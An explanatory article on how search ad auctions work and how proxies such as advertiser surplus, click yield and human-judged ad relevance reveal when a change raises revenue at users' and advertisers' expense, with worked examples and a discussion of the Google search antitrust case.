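# Measuring user and advertiser satisfaction when testing changes to an ad auction

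## How a search ad auction works and how changes to it are tested

Search engines auction the space around their results to advertisers. Each time someone enters a query, software picks the ads, puts them in order and calculates what each advertiser will owe if the person clicks. Engineers constantly change this system, for example by raising a minimum price, retraining the model that predicts clicks or making room for one more ad, and they need to know whether each change is an improvement.

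Revenue alone can make a bad change look good, because a search engine can earn more this month by charging advertisers more or crowding the page with ads, then lose the money later as advertisers and users gradually leave. Engineers therefore also track proxies, which are quantities they can measure soon and use to stand in for each group's satisfaction. Much of the reasoning behind this practice comes from Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), whose *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* studies the ad system at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They call a deliberate change to the system an intervention.

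### Users, advertisers and the publisher

A user who types a query wants a page that meets the need behind it, which sometimes means doing business with an advertiser. An advertiser wants customers who bring in enough business to cover the cost of the clicks. The publisher, here the company that runs the search engine, wants the revenue from those clicks. In the tutorial slides *Computational Advertising & Causality*, Bottou (2013) wrote that satisfied users come back and advertisers with a good return keep bidding, so a publisher that cares about next year's income has to keep both satisfied.

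Bottou and colleagues report from experience that users' continued satisfaction matters more to the publisher than to the advertisers, and they give this as the reason Bing's auction moved away from its textbook form. An advertiser can write a deceptive ad, collect the clicks and send people to a spam site. If those people then stop trusting ads, most of the loss falls on the publisher, which would have earned money from their later clicks on other advertisers' ads.

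### One auction, step by step

An advertiser submits its ad in advance, along with a set of keywords, a rule for how closely a query must match them, and a bid, which is the most it will pay for a click. It pays nothing if the ad is shown but not clicked. The same bid applies to many auctions, since one keyword can match many different queries.

When a query arrives, the engine first collects the eligible ads. In the example in Google's *The ad auction*, someone searches for "pizza delivery", and the system finds the ads with matching keywords and excludes any that target a different country.

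Next, a statistical model estimates the probability that this user will click on each eligible ad in each position on the page. The engine multiplies that probability by the bid to get the rank-score:

rank-score = bid per click × estimated probability of a click

Multiplying the bid, in dollars per click, by the probability of a click, in clicks per showing, gives an amount in dollars per showing. This is roughly what the advertiser is offering, on average, each time the ad appears, so a high bid amounts to a small offer if hardly anyone clicks the ad.

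The engine then chooses a layout, meaning which positions to fill and with which ads, so as to make the total of the rank-scores as large as possible. Two kinds of rule limit the choice. There are policies, such as one ad per advertiser on a page. And there is a reserve price, a minimum score that an ad needs in order to appear in a given position. If no ad reaches the minimum, the page carries no ads. On Bing at the time of the study, ads could go in the "mainline" above the search results or in a sidebar. Mainline ads drew more notice, which meant more clicks if they were relevant and more annoyance if they were not. (Microsoft has since stopped running text ads in Bing's sidebar in the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries.)

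The auction sets prices last. Under the generalized second-price auction, or GSP, an advertiser pays for each click the smallest bid that would have kept its position. *Online Ad Auctions* (Varian, 2009) gives this price as the next ad's bid times the next ad's click rate, divided by the click rate of the advertiser's own ad.

Suppose a page has room for one ad. Ad A bids $2 and has a click probability of 0.10. Ad B bids $3 and has a click probability of 0.05. A's rank-score is 0.20 and B's is 0.15, so A wins despite the lower bid. To stay ahead of B, A needs a score of at least 0.15, which it would reach with a bid of $1.50, so A pays $1.50 per click.

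A reserve price acts like one more competitor. With a reserve score of 0.10, nothing changes, because B's score is already higher. With a reserve of 0.18, A still wins but has to beat 0.18 instead of B's score, so its price rises to $1.80. With a reserve of 0.21, A drops out and the space stays empty. The reserve therefore affects both which ads users see and how much advertisers pay. Many queries attract only one advertiser, as Bottou pointed out, and then the reserve alone sets the price.

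Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, trace the GSP to Google in autumn 2001 and its launch to February 2002. They note that equilibrium bids in a GSP are generally not truthful. In a second-price auction for a single object, a buyer does best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to it. This does not hold in a GSP with several positions, so an advertiser's bid cannot be taken as what a click is worth to it.

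Google's public description of its auction still follows this design, with additions. Its version of the rank-score, called Ad Rank, combines the bid with the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the context of the search and Google's forecast of the effect of extras such as a phone number. According to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, an advertiser pays the minimum needed to clear the thresholds, which are Google's reserve prices, and beat the competitor immediately below. However, according to the same page, when the gap between two ads is wide, the higher one is more likely to win and may also pay more for that certainty. Google's *Ad Rank thresholds* explains that the thresholds are higher for low-quality ads and for positions near the top of the page, and that they vary with the topic of the search.

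By 2013, Bing had also added terms meant to represent user satisfaction to its auction scores, and discounts to some auctions. Bottou wrote about the combined effect of these adjustments, "I have never met anyone who could explain them to me." Auction theory explains a good deal about a standard GSP auction, but when a system's own designers can't fully follow how it works, the practical way to evaluate a change is to test it.

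### Testing a change

The standard test is a randomised experiment, often called an A/B test. Engineers build the new version, send a random share of the traffic to it and leave the rest on the old version. They first compare the per-page averages of ads, mainline ads, ad clicks (the click yield) and revenue. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

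Engineers can randomise page views or users, and the choice affects what the test measures. If they randomise page views, the same person can get the new version on one search and the old one on the next. Because every user sees a mixture, nobody builds up a habit in response to the new version in particular, and the comparison captures only the immediate effect. Bottou and colleagues deliberately chose this design when they varied reserve prices at Bing. If the engineers instead keep each user on one version and wait, the two groups can start to behave differently, since people who keep seeing poor ads may click less or search elsewhere. Bottou put the wait at a couple of months, compared with about two weeks for an ordinary test to give significant results.

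A test of a couple of weeks is too short to detect these reactions because each page only slightly raises or lowers one user's goodwill and a few advertisers' returns. Although a search engine serves thousands of pages a second, Bottou and colleagues estimate that these small effects become measurable only after a few weeks. Running every test for longer isn't practical. Hundreds of experiments were competing for Bing's traffic at any one time, and each needed a complete working version of the change before it could start.

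Running the test longer does not help much in measuring how advertisers respond. An advertiser normally enters one bid, which goes into auctions in both halves of the test. If the new version makes clicks more expensive and the advertiser cuts its bid in response, revenue falls in both halves, so the effect of the cut mostly doesn't show up in the comparison. Splitting the advertisers instead raises the question of which version to run when an auction contains advertisers from both groups. Bottou and colleagues think it "probably impossible" to control for users and advertisers at the same time.

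The user and advertiser reactions that a short test misses can be large enough to reverse its conclusion. In one of Bottou's examples, the publisher requires ads to be more relevant before it will show them. Fewer ads appear and revenue falls at once, which is all a short test would record. Over time, users learn that the remaining ads are worth looking at and click on them more, which may make up for the lost revenue. Advertisers also change their bids, though Bottou does not predict whether they will bid more or less, since they now get fewer clicks but from more interested people.

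### The isolation assumption

Bottou and colleagues name this blind spot and define it precisely. They describe a single page as a chain of causes that starts from two inputs, a user with some intention and the stock of ads that advertisers have supplied. The intention leads to a query. The query and the stock of ads determine which ads are eligible and the bids for them. Scores follow, then the choice of ads and their prices, then clicks, then revenue.

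A statistician needs many independent repetitions to learn about such a chain from data, but real pages influence one another. A complete model would link every page the publisher has ever served into a single trial, which would provide only one data point. The analyst therefore assumes that what happens on one page does not affect later pages. This is called the isolation assumption, after the term in thermodynamics for a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. Mathematically, the user and available ads for each page are drawn, independently of other pages, from one fixed, unknown probability distribution.

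The assumption leaves out two feedback loops. In the first, the ads on a page and what happens after a click affect whether the user returns and how readily they click next time. In the second, advertisers set new bids based on the clicks they received and the prices they paid. Under the assumption, an intervention can change which ads appear and what they cost, but not whether users return, how readily they click on later visits, or how advertisers bid.

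This assumption is not strictly true. Even without any intervention, users and advertisers watch their budgets towards the end of the month, so one page is not quite independent of the next. The assumption is instead part of the question being asked. Researchers at Bing asked how the system would have performed with different reserve prices "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". Data can answer that question, but the answer is not a reliable forecast of what will happen after launch, when users and advertisers can react.

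Textbook auction theory makes a similar simplification. Under mild assumptions, the seller of a single object earns the most by setting a reserve price above what the object is worth to the seller and accepting that it will sometimes go unsold. Bottou objected that this result covers a single auction, whereas a search engine sells to the same buyers repeatedly, and the best auction for the seller may leave a buyer quite unhappy.

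Bottou and colleagues conclude that an isolation assumption holds only up to a point, so anyone who uses one should state it clearly and keep checking it. Revenue is not a suitable check "because we could easily generate revenue at the expense of" users and advertisers. They call for additional measurements as proxies for the satisfaction of both groups, and give two noteworthy examples. Ad relevance, as estimated by human judges, concerns the user loop, and advertiser surplus, as estimated from the auctions, concerns the advertiser loop. Both measures are available in days and are supposed to move in the same direction as the slower reactions of users and advertisers, but they might not. The passage gives no figures on how well either measure predicts what users or advertisers later do.

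### Value, revenue and surplus

Ad relevance is easy enough to grasp as an idea, but surplus needs a definition. A click is worth something to the advertiser, because some of the people who click go on to buy. The total worth of the clicks to the advertisers is the advertisement value. The publisher takes part of it as revenue. What the advertisers keep, the value of their clicks minus what they paid for them, is the advertiser surplus. It follows from the definitions that

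advertisement value = publisher revenue + advertiser surplus

Bottou and colleagues write a single advertiser's surplus as V × Y − Z, where V is the value of one click, Y the expected number of clicks and Z the expected payment. Summing this over all advertisers gives the identity for the whole system. Varian prefers the word "surplus" to "profit" because advertisers must still pay their fixed costs out of it.

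In the example of ad A, suppose a click is worth $2.50 to the advertiser and the page appears a thousand times. If A is shown, it gets a hundred clicks in total. Under the isolation assumption, the advertiser's bid stays at $2 throughout.

| Reserve score | Price per click | Advertisement value | Revenue | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $1.50 | $250 | $150 | $100 |
| 0.18 | $1.80 | $250 | $180 | $70 |
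| 0.21 | ad not shown | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Raising the reserve from 0.10 to 0.18 increases revenue by 20 per cent. Users see the same ad and click on it just as often, so the change creates no new value, and the publisher's extra $30 comes entirely from A. If A also has fixed costs of $80, the change turns its profit into a loss, and it eventually stops advertising. B's score of 0.15 is below the new reserve, so the ad space is then left empty and the publisher earns nothing. A test that ended before A left would show only the 20 per cent gain.

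Bottou described a pie that the price divides between publisher and advertisers, and the identity makes this exact, with the pie being the total value of the clicks. Revenue can grow because that total has grown or because the publisher takes a larger share, and revenue alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Click yield helps to tell them apart, since more clicks mean more total value if the average value of a click stays the same. Bottou and colleagues therefore favour click yield as a measure when advertisers' reactions to prices aren't observed, because more clicks usually benefit both sides, while more revenue per page often comes at the advertiser's expense.

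The identity has no term for users, who pay nothing in the auction. A misleading ad that attracts many clicks can raise value, revenue and surplus together, because even spam advertisers place a monetary value on visits to their sites.

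## How revenue can rise while users and advertisers lose

A search engine can raise its ad revenue in several ways without making clicks more valuable. In *Pricing in Search Advertising*, a set of slides from her time at Harvard and Microsoft, Athey calls these controls "dials". They include the number of ad slots, the reserve prices and the formulas for scoring ads. A team at the search engine adjusts them to balance the interests of users and advertisers against revenue, and may reset them for the holiday season or an economic downturn. Some adjustments make advertisers pay more, while others waste users' time or reduce their trust, so a proxy that detects one kind of harm can easily miss another.

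### Reserve prices

Suppose a page has one ad slot that gets 10 clicks whichever ad fills it. Two advertisers bid $4 and $1 per click. Each bids what a click is worth to them, which makes sense when there is only one slot. The $4 bidder wins and pays $1 per click, so the publisher earns $10 and the winner keeps the other $30 of the $40 that the clicks are worth.

Now the publisher sets a reserve of $3. The same ad wins and gets the same 10 clicks, but each click costs $3. Revenue triples to $30 and surplus falls to $10. Click yield stays the same, so a team that watched only revenue and clicks would see the gain and miss the drop in surplus.

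In practice the publisher doesn't know what clicks are worth, and its reserve will sometimes be too high. Suppose that in half of the auctions the top bidder values a click at $2 instead of $4. Without a reserve, every auction still brings in $10. With the $3 reserve, an auction with a $4 bidder brings in $30 and an auction with a $2 bidder brings in nothing, because neither bid reaches the minimum. The averages per auction are:

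| | Clicks | Advertisement value | Revenue | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 10 | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| Reserve of $3 | 5 | $20 | $15 | $5 |

Revenue rises by half, but the total value of the clicks falls by a third, and the value advertisers have left after paying for them falls by three quarters. This time the team could at least see from the fall in clicks that something was wrong.

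How much this matters depends on how often the reserve, rather than a rival's bid, sets the price. Athey's slides give the share as "a substantial portion of clicks", without a figure.

### When a higher reserve helps users

A higher reserve can also make a page better, because a weak ad may be less useful than the unpaid result it displaces. Athey charts revenue, user utility and advertiser utility against the reserve. User utility rises at first, as poor ads give way to better unpaid results, then falls as the reserve removes ads that were more useful than whatever replaces them. Advertisers get no such benefit, and Athey describes their interests as in conflict with medium-term revenue. The slides give no data behind the curves, so they explain why user utility can peak at an intermediate reserve, but not where that peak would be on a real search engine.

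Whether a reserve removes the right ads also depends on how the publisher defines it. A minimum bid removes advertisers who offer little per click. A minimum rank-score sets a higher minimum price per click for ads that few people click. With a reserve score of 0.18, an advertiser has to pay at least $1.80 per click for an ad with a click probability of 0.10, and at least $3.60 for an ad with a probability of 0.05. This makes the reserve a rough filter for quality, but advertisers can get past it by bidding more. Bottou and colleagues point out that an advertiser can raise the score of an irrelevant ad by temporarily increasing its bid.

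If a higher reserve increases revenue by 5 per cent, that increase does not show whether the page has become better or worse for users.

### Estimating the effect of a reserve from logged pages

Engineers choosing a reserve want to compare many different levels, but running a separate A/B test for each one would take too long. Estimates from ordinary logs are quicker to get but can be badly wrong, as Bottou and colleagues showed using three hours of Bing traffic.

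The researchers asked whether a strong ad at the top of the page helps the ad below it. They compared 2,000 pages where Bing's model estimated the top ad's click probability at below 0.15 with 2,000 where the estimate was higher. Users clicked the second ad on 6.2 per cent of the pages with a weak top ad and 7.5 per cent of the pages with a strong one, so a strong top ad seemed to help. But the pattern reversed when the researchers also split the pages by the second ad's estimated click probability. Where that estimate was low, users clicked the second ad on 5.1 per cent of pages with a weak top ad and 4.8 per cent of pages with a strong one. Where it was high, the rates were 18.1 and 15.6 per cent. The most likely explanation is that people click more on every ad when their search is more commercial.

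Logs about reserves have the same problem if the reserve varies with the query, since the query also affects how people click. The researchers got round this by adding chance. On each page in one share of Bing's traffic, they multiplied all the mainline reserves by a random number m:

m = ρ × exp(−σ²/2 + σε)

ε is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve), ρ is the average multiplier, and σ controls the spread. The researchers set ρ to 1 and σ to 0.3, which kept reserves at their usual level on average and put 95 per cent of the multipliers between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks.

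Because m is random, pages with high multipliers have the same mix of users and queries as pages with low ones. The researchers can therefore estimate what would have happened under a different average multiplier, ρ*, by giving more weight to the pages whose multipliers would have been more common under it:

weight of page i = p(mᵢ; ρ*, σ) ÷ p(mᵢ; ρ, σ)

estimated clicks per page = the average, over all pages, of (clicks on page i × weight of page i)

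The function p is the multiplier's probability density, which measures how likely a value close to mᵢ is. If we want to know what would have happened with reserves 20 per cent higher, ρ* is 1.2. A page that got a multiplier of 1.2 then counts as about 1.32 pages, and a page that got 0.8 counts as about 0.58.

Reweighting uses the clicks that real users made, so it doesn't need a theory of how people decide what to click. This helps a lot because the engineers know how Bing's software turns bids into a page of ads but, as Bottou and colleagues note, not how a page of ads turns into clicks. The engineers can also use the same data to answer many other questions, such as what would happen if reserves rose for "car insurance" but stayed the same for "common cause principle".

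The estimates become unreliable when the new reserve is far from any in the data, because a few pages then get enormous weights and dominate the average. The researchers drop the five pages with the largest weights and widen the margin of error to account for them. They also report separately how much of the uncertainty comes from having too few pages, which more data would fix, and how much from having tried too narrow a range of reserves, which would require a new experiment. At Bing, the uncertainty from too narrow a range grew sharply when they estimated results for reserves outside that range. Revenue was harder to estimate than clicks, because a few very competitive queries have high prices.

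As a check, the researchers ran an equally large share of traffic with reserves about 18 per cent lower. The measured ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the method's predictions. Compared with untouched traffic, the randomisation only slightly increased the number of mainline ads and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

Bing also randomised the check by page view, so the check left out user and advertiser reactions too. The close match therefore supports the method only under the isolation assumption. In the one-slot example, the method would correctly predict that a $3 reserve triples revenue. It would not measure the advertiser's $20 loss unless the team also estimated surplus from the same pages, and it could not predict how the advertiser would respond to that loss.

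Bing has also used a method that relies less on live experiments. In *Genie*, Bayir, Xu and colleagues (2018) describe a simulator that reruns Bing's auction code on past searches with different settings and predicts clicks on the resulting pages with a trained model. They built it partly because Bing's engineers change the system so often. If another team's update changes the inputs halfway through a reweighting experiment, the older data may become unusable, and collection then has to start again. The simulator can keep using the older data, and it can test a completely new policy without exposing users to it. By 2018 it was running more than 10,000 jobs a year.

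However, the simulator's clicks are predictions, and they are less reliable for large changes to the settings, which produce pages unlike those used to train the model. The simulator also keeps the original queries and advertiser data fixed unless the engineers deliberately alter them. A simulated rise in reserves, like a reweighted one, therefore shows the extra revenue before anyone has reacted to the price.

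### Squashing

The price that a winning advertiser pays depends on its own click probability as well as on the runner-up's score, which gives the publisher another way to raise prices. Under squashing, the engine raises the click probability to a power α below one before it calculates the score:

score = bid × (click probability)^α

An auction can rank ads by the bid multiplied by the click probability raised to a power α. *Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions*, by Roberts, Gunawardena and colleagues, credits this idea to a 2007 paper by Lahaie and Pennock. Setting α to 1 gives the usual rank-score, and setting it to 0 ranks ads by bid alone, as Yahoo originally did. Values in between shrink the advantage of an ad that people like to click, so a rival with a high bid and a less attractive ad comes closer to winning, and the winner has to pay more to stay ahead.

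The two ads from the previous section show the effect. Ad A bids $2 and has a click probability of 0.10, and ad B bids $3 and has a click probability of 0.05. If the bids stay the same, a thousand pages produce:

| α | Winner | Price per click | Clicks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $1.50 | 100 | $150 |
| 0.75 | A | $1.78 | 100 | $178 |
| 0.5 | B | $2.83 | 50 | $141 |

Mild squashing works much like a higher reserve. The same ad gets the same clicks, and the publisher's extra $28 comes out of A's surplus. Stronger squashing gives the slot to an ad that half as many people click, and in this example it also goes too far for the publisher's own good. (Roberts and colleagues get a similar effect by subtracting the reserve from each bid before ranking the ads.)

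Athey says that revenue typically rises when a search engine lowers the top bidder's quality score and raises the runner-up's. She calls squashing a form of price discrimination. She adds that search engines don't reveal how they calculate quality scores or what the formulas are meant to achieve. An advertiser whose clicks become more expensive may therefore not know whether a rival has bid more or the search engine has changed the exponent it applies to quality scores.

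Squashing makes the auction work as if its click predictions were less informative. The opposite change, a more accurate click model, can reduce the engine's revenue while making almost everyone else better off. In a simplified version of an example from Athey's slides, two advertisers each value a click at $2 and bid that amount, and each ad has an average click probability of 0.10. A crude model predicts 0.10 for both ads every time, so they tie and the winner pays its full bid of $2 per click. A thousand pages then produce 100 clicks, $200 in revenue and no surplus for the advertisers.

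In fact, half of the users prefer one ad and half prefer the other. People click the ad they prefer with probability 0.12 and the other one with probability 0.08. A better model predicts this difference, so each group sees its preferred ad and clicks rise to 120. But each winning ad now has a higher predicted click rate than its rival, so the price per click falls to $2 × 0.08 ÷ 0.12, or about $1.33. Revenue drops to $160, while advertisers gain a surplus of $80. A team that judged the new model by revenue would reject it, even though users get better ads and the total value of the clicks rises by 20 per cent.

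Bottou and colleagues expected something similar from a more accurate model of the second ad on Bing's pages. On commercial searches, the new model would give that ad a lower click probability. More of these ads would then fall below the mainline reserve and move to the sidebar, where fewer people click, and Bing would probably lose clicks and revenue. Engineers could lower the reserve to compensate, but they couldn't predict the resulting revenue from the existing data.

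### More ads and misleading ads

Adding an ad slot, or lowering the reserve so that more slots fill, raises revenue but pushes the unpaid results further down the page. Advertisers may well be pleased, since more of them get clicks, and surplus can rise along with revenue. Users are worse off because they have to scroll past ads to find what they were looking for. Bottou and colleagues warn that too many irrelevant ads can teach people to ignore ads altogether (ads blindness) or drive them to another search engine.

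PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) summarises a story of this kind that Google has told about Yahoo in its antitrust defence. In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine in its Firefox browser. Users disliked the change and searched less through the default. Yahoo responded by showing more ads, which made its pages worse, and Mozilla eventually went back to Google. The episode suggests how a search engine that makes up for lost traffic with more ads can give its remaining users another reason to leave, and so lose more traffic. But Google has an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Even on its account, users were already leaving before Yahoo added the ads, so the episode can't show that the ads drove them away.

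To see how a deceptive ad can raise value, revenue and surplus together, suppose a new ad, C, competes with A and B. It promises something that the advertiser doesn't sell, so it attracts a lot of clicks, with a probability of 0.20. Each click is worth $1.60 to the advertiser, which bids that amount. C's rank-score is 0.32, which easily beats A's 0.20. Assume, as before, that a click is worth $2.50 to A. With no squashing and no reserve above the runner-up's score, the results for a thousand pages are:

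| Winner | Clicks | Price per click | Advertisement value | Revenue | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 100 | $1.50 | $250 | $150 | $100 |
| C, deceptive | 200 | $1.00 | $320 | $200 | $120 |

Revenue, surplus and click yield all improve, but 200 people land on a page they didn't want to visit. C also pays less per click than A did, because the pricing rule rewards ads that people click. Raising the reserve doesn't help much, since it would have to exceed 0.32 to remove C, and that would remove A and B too.

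The engine can deal with C by giving it a quality score lower than its click probability. Athey mentions ads whose text might confuse users as a case where this improves the ranking. But an engine that can set scores this way can also use them to charge more, as squashing does. To set the scores properly, the engine needs evidence about users that doesn't come from clicks or payments.

### How a bug raised Bing's revenue

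Ad revenue can also rise when the unpaid results get worse. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a test at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. These figures imply that Bing earned roughly 18 per cent more per query.

Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again. People also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked better next to bad results. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals at the time, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and by those standards the broken version appeared very successful. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if short-term queries and revenue were the right measures, Bing should make its results worse on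 purpose. They compare the broken version to a shop that raises its prices, which earns more at first and then loses customers to competitors.

To find a better measure, they broke the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users doesn't help in judging an A/B test, because the design of the test determines how many people see each version. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session are hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Sessions per user is a better measure, since it should go up if people like the search engine enough to come back. Kohavi and colleagues made it a key part of how Bing judges experiments. They advise against using revenue per user unless the team also checks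 that measures such as sessions per user haven't got worse.

The paper doesn't report any later loss of users caused by the bug, so the long-term harm is an inference. The example is still convincing because nobody needed a metric to know that the broken results were worse. In an ordinary test, engineers don't have that independent knowledge, and they would be very tempted to accept a change that raised revenue by 30 per cent.

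About 80 per cent of Google queries, such as "how to perform CPR", bring in no ad revenue, according to PPC Land's report on Google's appeal brief. If a change worsens the results for those searches, that harm will reduce revenue only if people also start taking their commercial searches elsewhere.

### Google's text-ad prices in court

The usual argument against raising revenue at the expense of users and advertisers, that they will eventually leave, is weaker when they have no good alternative. A US court has found that Google's advertisers lacked good alternatives.

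In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text ads. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes his finding that Google had used its monopoly power to charge "supracompetitive prices" for text ads, meaning prices higher than competition would have allowed. The judge also wrote that Google "in fact has profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level," a passage Israel reproduced on a courtroom slide in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

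The word "profitably" matters for anyone testing an ad auction, because the higher prices would not have been profitable if enough advertisers had left or cut their spending. The finding therefore implies that even a very long test, with every advertiser reaction included, could show that a price increase raised revenue when it was bad for advertisers. A long test avoids the error of measuring too early, but its revenue results still don't measure how advertisers are doing. The finding is also not an estimate of advertiser surplus, which depends in part on what the clicks were worth, and a legal conclusion about prices across a market doesn't show how much any one change to the auction took from advertisers.

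The same slide also lists two ways in which the judge found that the product had become worse for advertisers. They received less information in their search query reports, which list what people had searched for when the ads appeared, and they could no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google decides which searches are close enough to an advertiser's keywords. According to Athey's slides, a search engine that matches keywords broadly chooses which advertisers compete in each auction, and letting more of them in raises prices at the expense of relevance. In the one-slot example, an extra bidder at $3 would have the same effect on the winner as the $3 reserve.

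Google appealed the ruling in January 2026. Mulholland (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". According to PPC Land, Google's May brief largely accepts the judge's account of the facts but argues that he applied the wrong legal tests. Google says that he defined the search market too narrowly by leaving out specialised sites such as Amazon and Booking.com, which compete for the same commercial queries, and that it has no monopoly once they are counted. A price increase should cost Google more if advertisers can easily move their budgets to such sites. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) calls Google's challenge to the finding about text ads "meritless".

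Meanwhile, the court has ordered remedies meant to open the market to competitors. They include giving competitors access to some of Google's search index and user data, and requiring Google to syndicate its search results and text ads (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, December 2025). Syndication lets a rival search engine show ads from Google's advertisers and earn money from them. Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026. The Justice Department and a group of states filed notices of their own appeal against the remedies ruling that day (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Both sides have since asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

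## Ad relevance judged by people and by language models

A search engine can find out whether an ad suits a search, without relying on clicks or payments, by asking people to grade the match. The average of many such grades is ad relevance, which Bottou and colleagues suggested as a proxy for user satisfaction. People did nearly all the grading until a few years ago. Language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, now do much of it at a tiny fraction of the cost.

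### How judges grade an ad

Engineers sample queries and run each one through the old and new versions of the ad system. They show judges each query with the ads it produced, in random order and without saying which version chose them. The judge reads each ad, ideally opens its landing page, and picks a grade from a written scale.

Aiello, Arapakis and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Relevance in Sponsored Search*, describe a large exercise of this kind at Yahoo. 45 judges graded 170,000 pairs of a query and an ad, drawn from about 1,200 queries. Each judge practised on trial pairs, discussed the grades with the researchers, and then graded 150 to 300 pairs a day, a limit meant to keep quality high. The scale had six grades:

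| Grade | When a judge should give it |
|---|---|
| Perfect match | The query is very specific and the ad meets it exactly, as an official vendor's page would |
| Highly relevant | A click would lead to a very useful page |
| Relevant | The topic fits well, but not the exact intent |
| Somewhat relevant | A click would probably lead to a somewhat useful page |
| Barely relevant | The ad promises nothing useful, though the vendor may sell something related |
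| Irrelevant | The ad has nothing to do with the query, or the vendor can't possibly offer what it claims |

The researchers preferred six grades to a simple choice between good and bad because some mistakes matter more than others. Wrongly removing a somewhat relevant ad, for example, is worse than wrongly removing a barely relevant one. Judges might have agreed more often with only two grades. Walmart grades the ads on its shopping site from 0 ("embarrassing") to 4 ("excellent"), according to *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval* (2026).

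Yahoo's judges saw the ad's title, text and displayed web address but were told not to open the landing page, so their grades didn't reflect whether the page matched the ad.

### From grades to a comparison

Users notice the top ad most, so its grade should count for more. If gₖ is the grade of the ad in position k and wₖ is the weight of that position, then

page relevance = sum of (wₖ × gₖ) ÷ sum of wₖ

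A common weight for position k is 1 ÷ log₂(1 + k), which gives 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

Suppose a new version of the system adds a third ad slot. In a GSP auction the third ad's score already set the price of the second ad, so the top two prices stay the same. Suppose also that users click on the top two ads as often as before. A thousand pages then produce:

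| Position | Grade (0 to 4) | Clicks | Price per click | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 | $1.50 | $90 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | $1.00 | $30 |
| 3 (new) | 1 | 10 | $0.80 | $8 |

Revenue rises from $120 to $128, or by about 7 per cent, while page relevance falls from 3.61 to 3.00.

The result depends on how the formula treats an empty slot. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search*, use the same weights for Pinterest's search results, but divide by the score of a page with 25 perfect results. That makes sense for search results, which usually fill the page. If a team did the same with three ad slots, an empty slot would count as zero, and the new version's score would rise from 0.69 to 0.75 because a poor ad scores higher than an empty slot. A team can avoid this by giving poor ads a negative value. When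 Walmart trains the model that finds candidate ads, it converts each grade to (grade − 2) ÷ 2, so an ad graded 1 counts as −0.5.

The team then has to decide whether the fall in the average could be due to chance. If both versions answer the same n queries, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between them, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

average difference ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n

Suppose the third slot fills on only one page in ten, and that relevance on those pages falls by 0.4 on average. Over all traffic it falls by 0.04. Suppose also that page scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, and that the changes on affected pages have a standard deviation of 1. Three ways of drawing the sample give very different precision:

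| Sample | Estimated change over all traffic | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pages from each version, with different queries | −0.04 | −0.15 to +0.07 |
| The same 1,000 queries in both versions | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.02 |
| 1,000 queries whose ads changed, with the result multiplied by 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 |

Testing both versions on the same queries keeps differences in search difficulty from affecting the comparison. Sampling only pages whose ads changed, which software can identify by comparing the two sets of ads, also spares judges from grading identical pages. The overall effect is then the measured difference multiplied by the share of traffic affected. If that share is a tenth, leaving out this step makes a fall in relevance look ten times too large.

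It also matters whether queries are sampled in proportion to traffic. Aiello and colleagues took equal numbers of queries from ten popularity bands, which is useful for training a model that has to handle rare searches. But a plain average of the grades for those queries would not describe what a typical user sees.

At Pinterest, most of the variation in relevance is between queries. Wang and colleagues therefore divide queries by topic and popularity and sample from each group. This change and a larger sample reduced the smallest difference they could reliably detect from 1.3–1.5 per cent to 0.25 per cent or less. Most of the improvement came from the grouping. They include only queries that appear in both halves of the A/B test, so their result doesn't cover searches that appeared in only one.

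### How much judges agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two judges give the same grade, but this can be misleading. Two judges who each call 80 per cent of ads relevant would agree on 68 per cent of them even if they graded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges agree on 82 per cent of the ads, kappa is 0.14 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a scale with several grades, weighted versions of kappa count a gap of three grades as worse than a gap of one.

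Trained judges at Walmart give the same grade on a five-grade scale 89 per cent of the time, according to *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The Yahoo study has no comparable figure because only one judge graded each pair.

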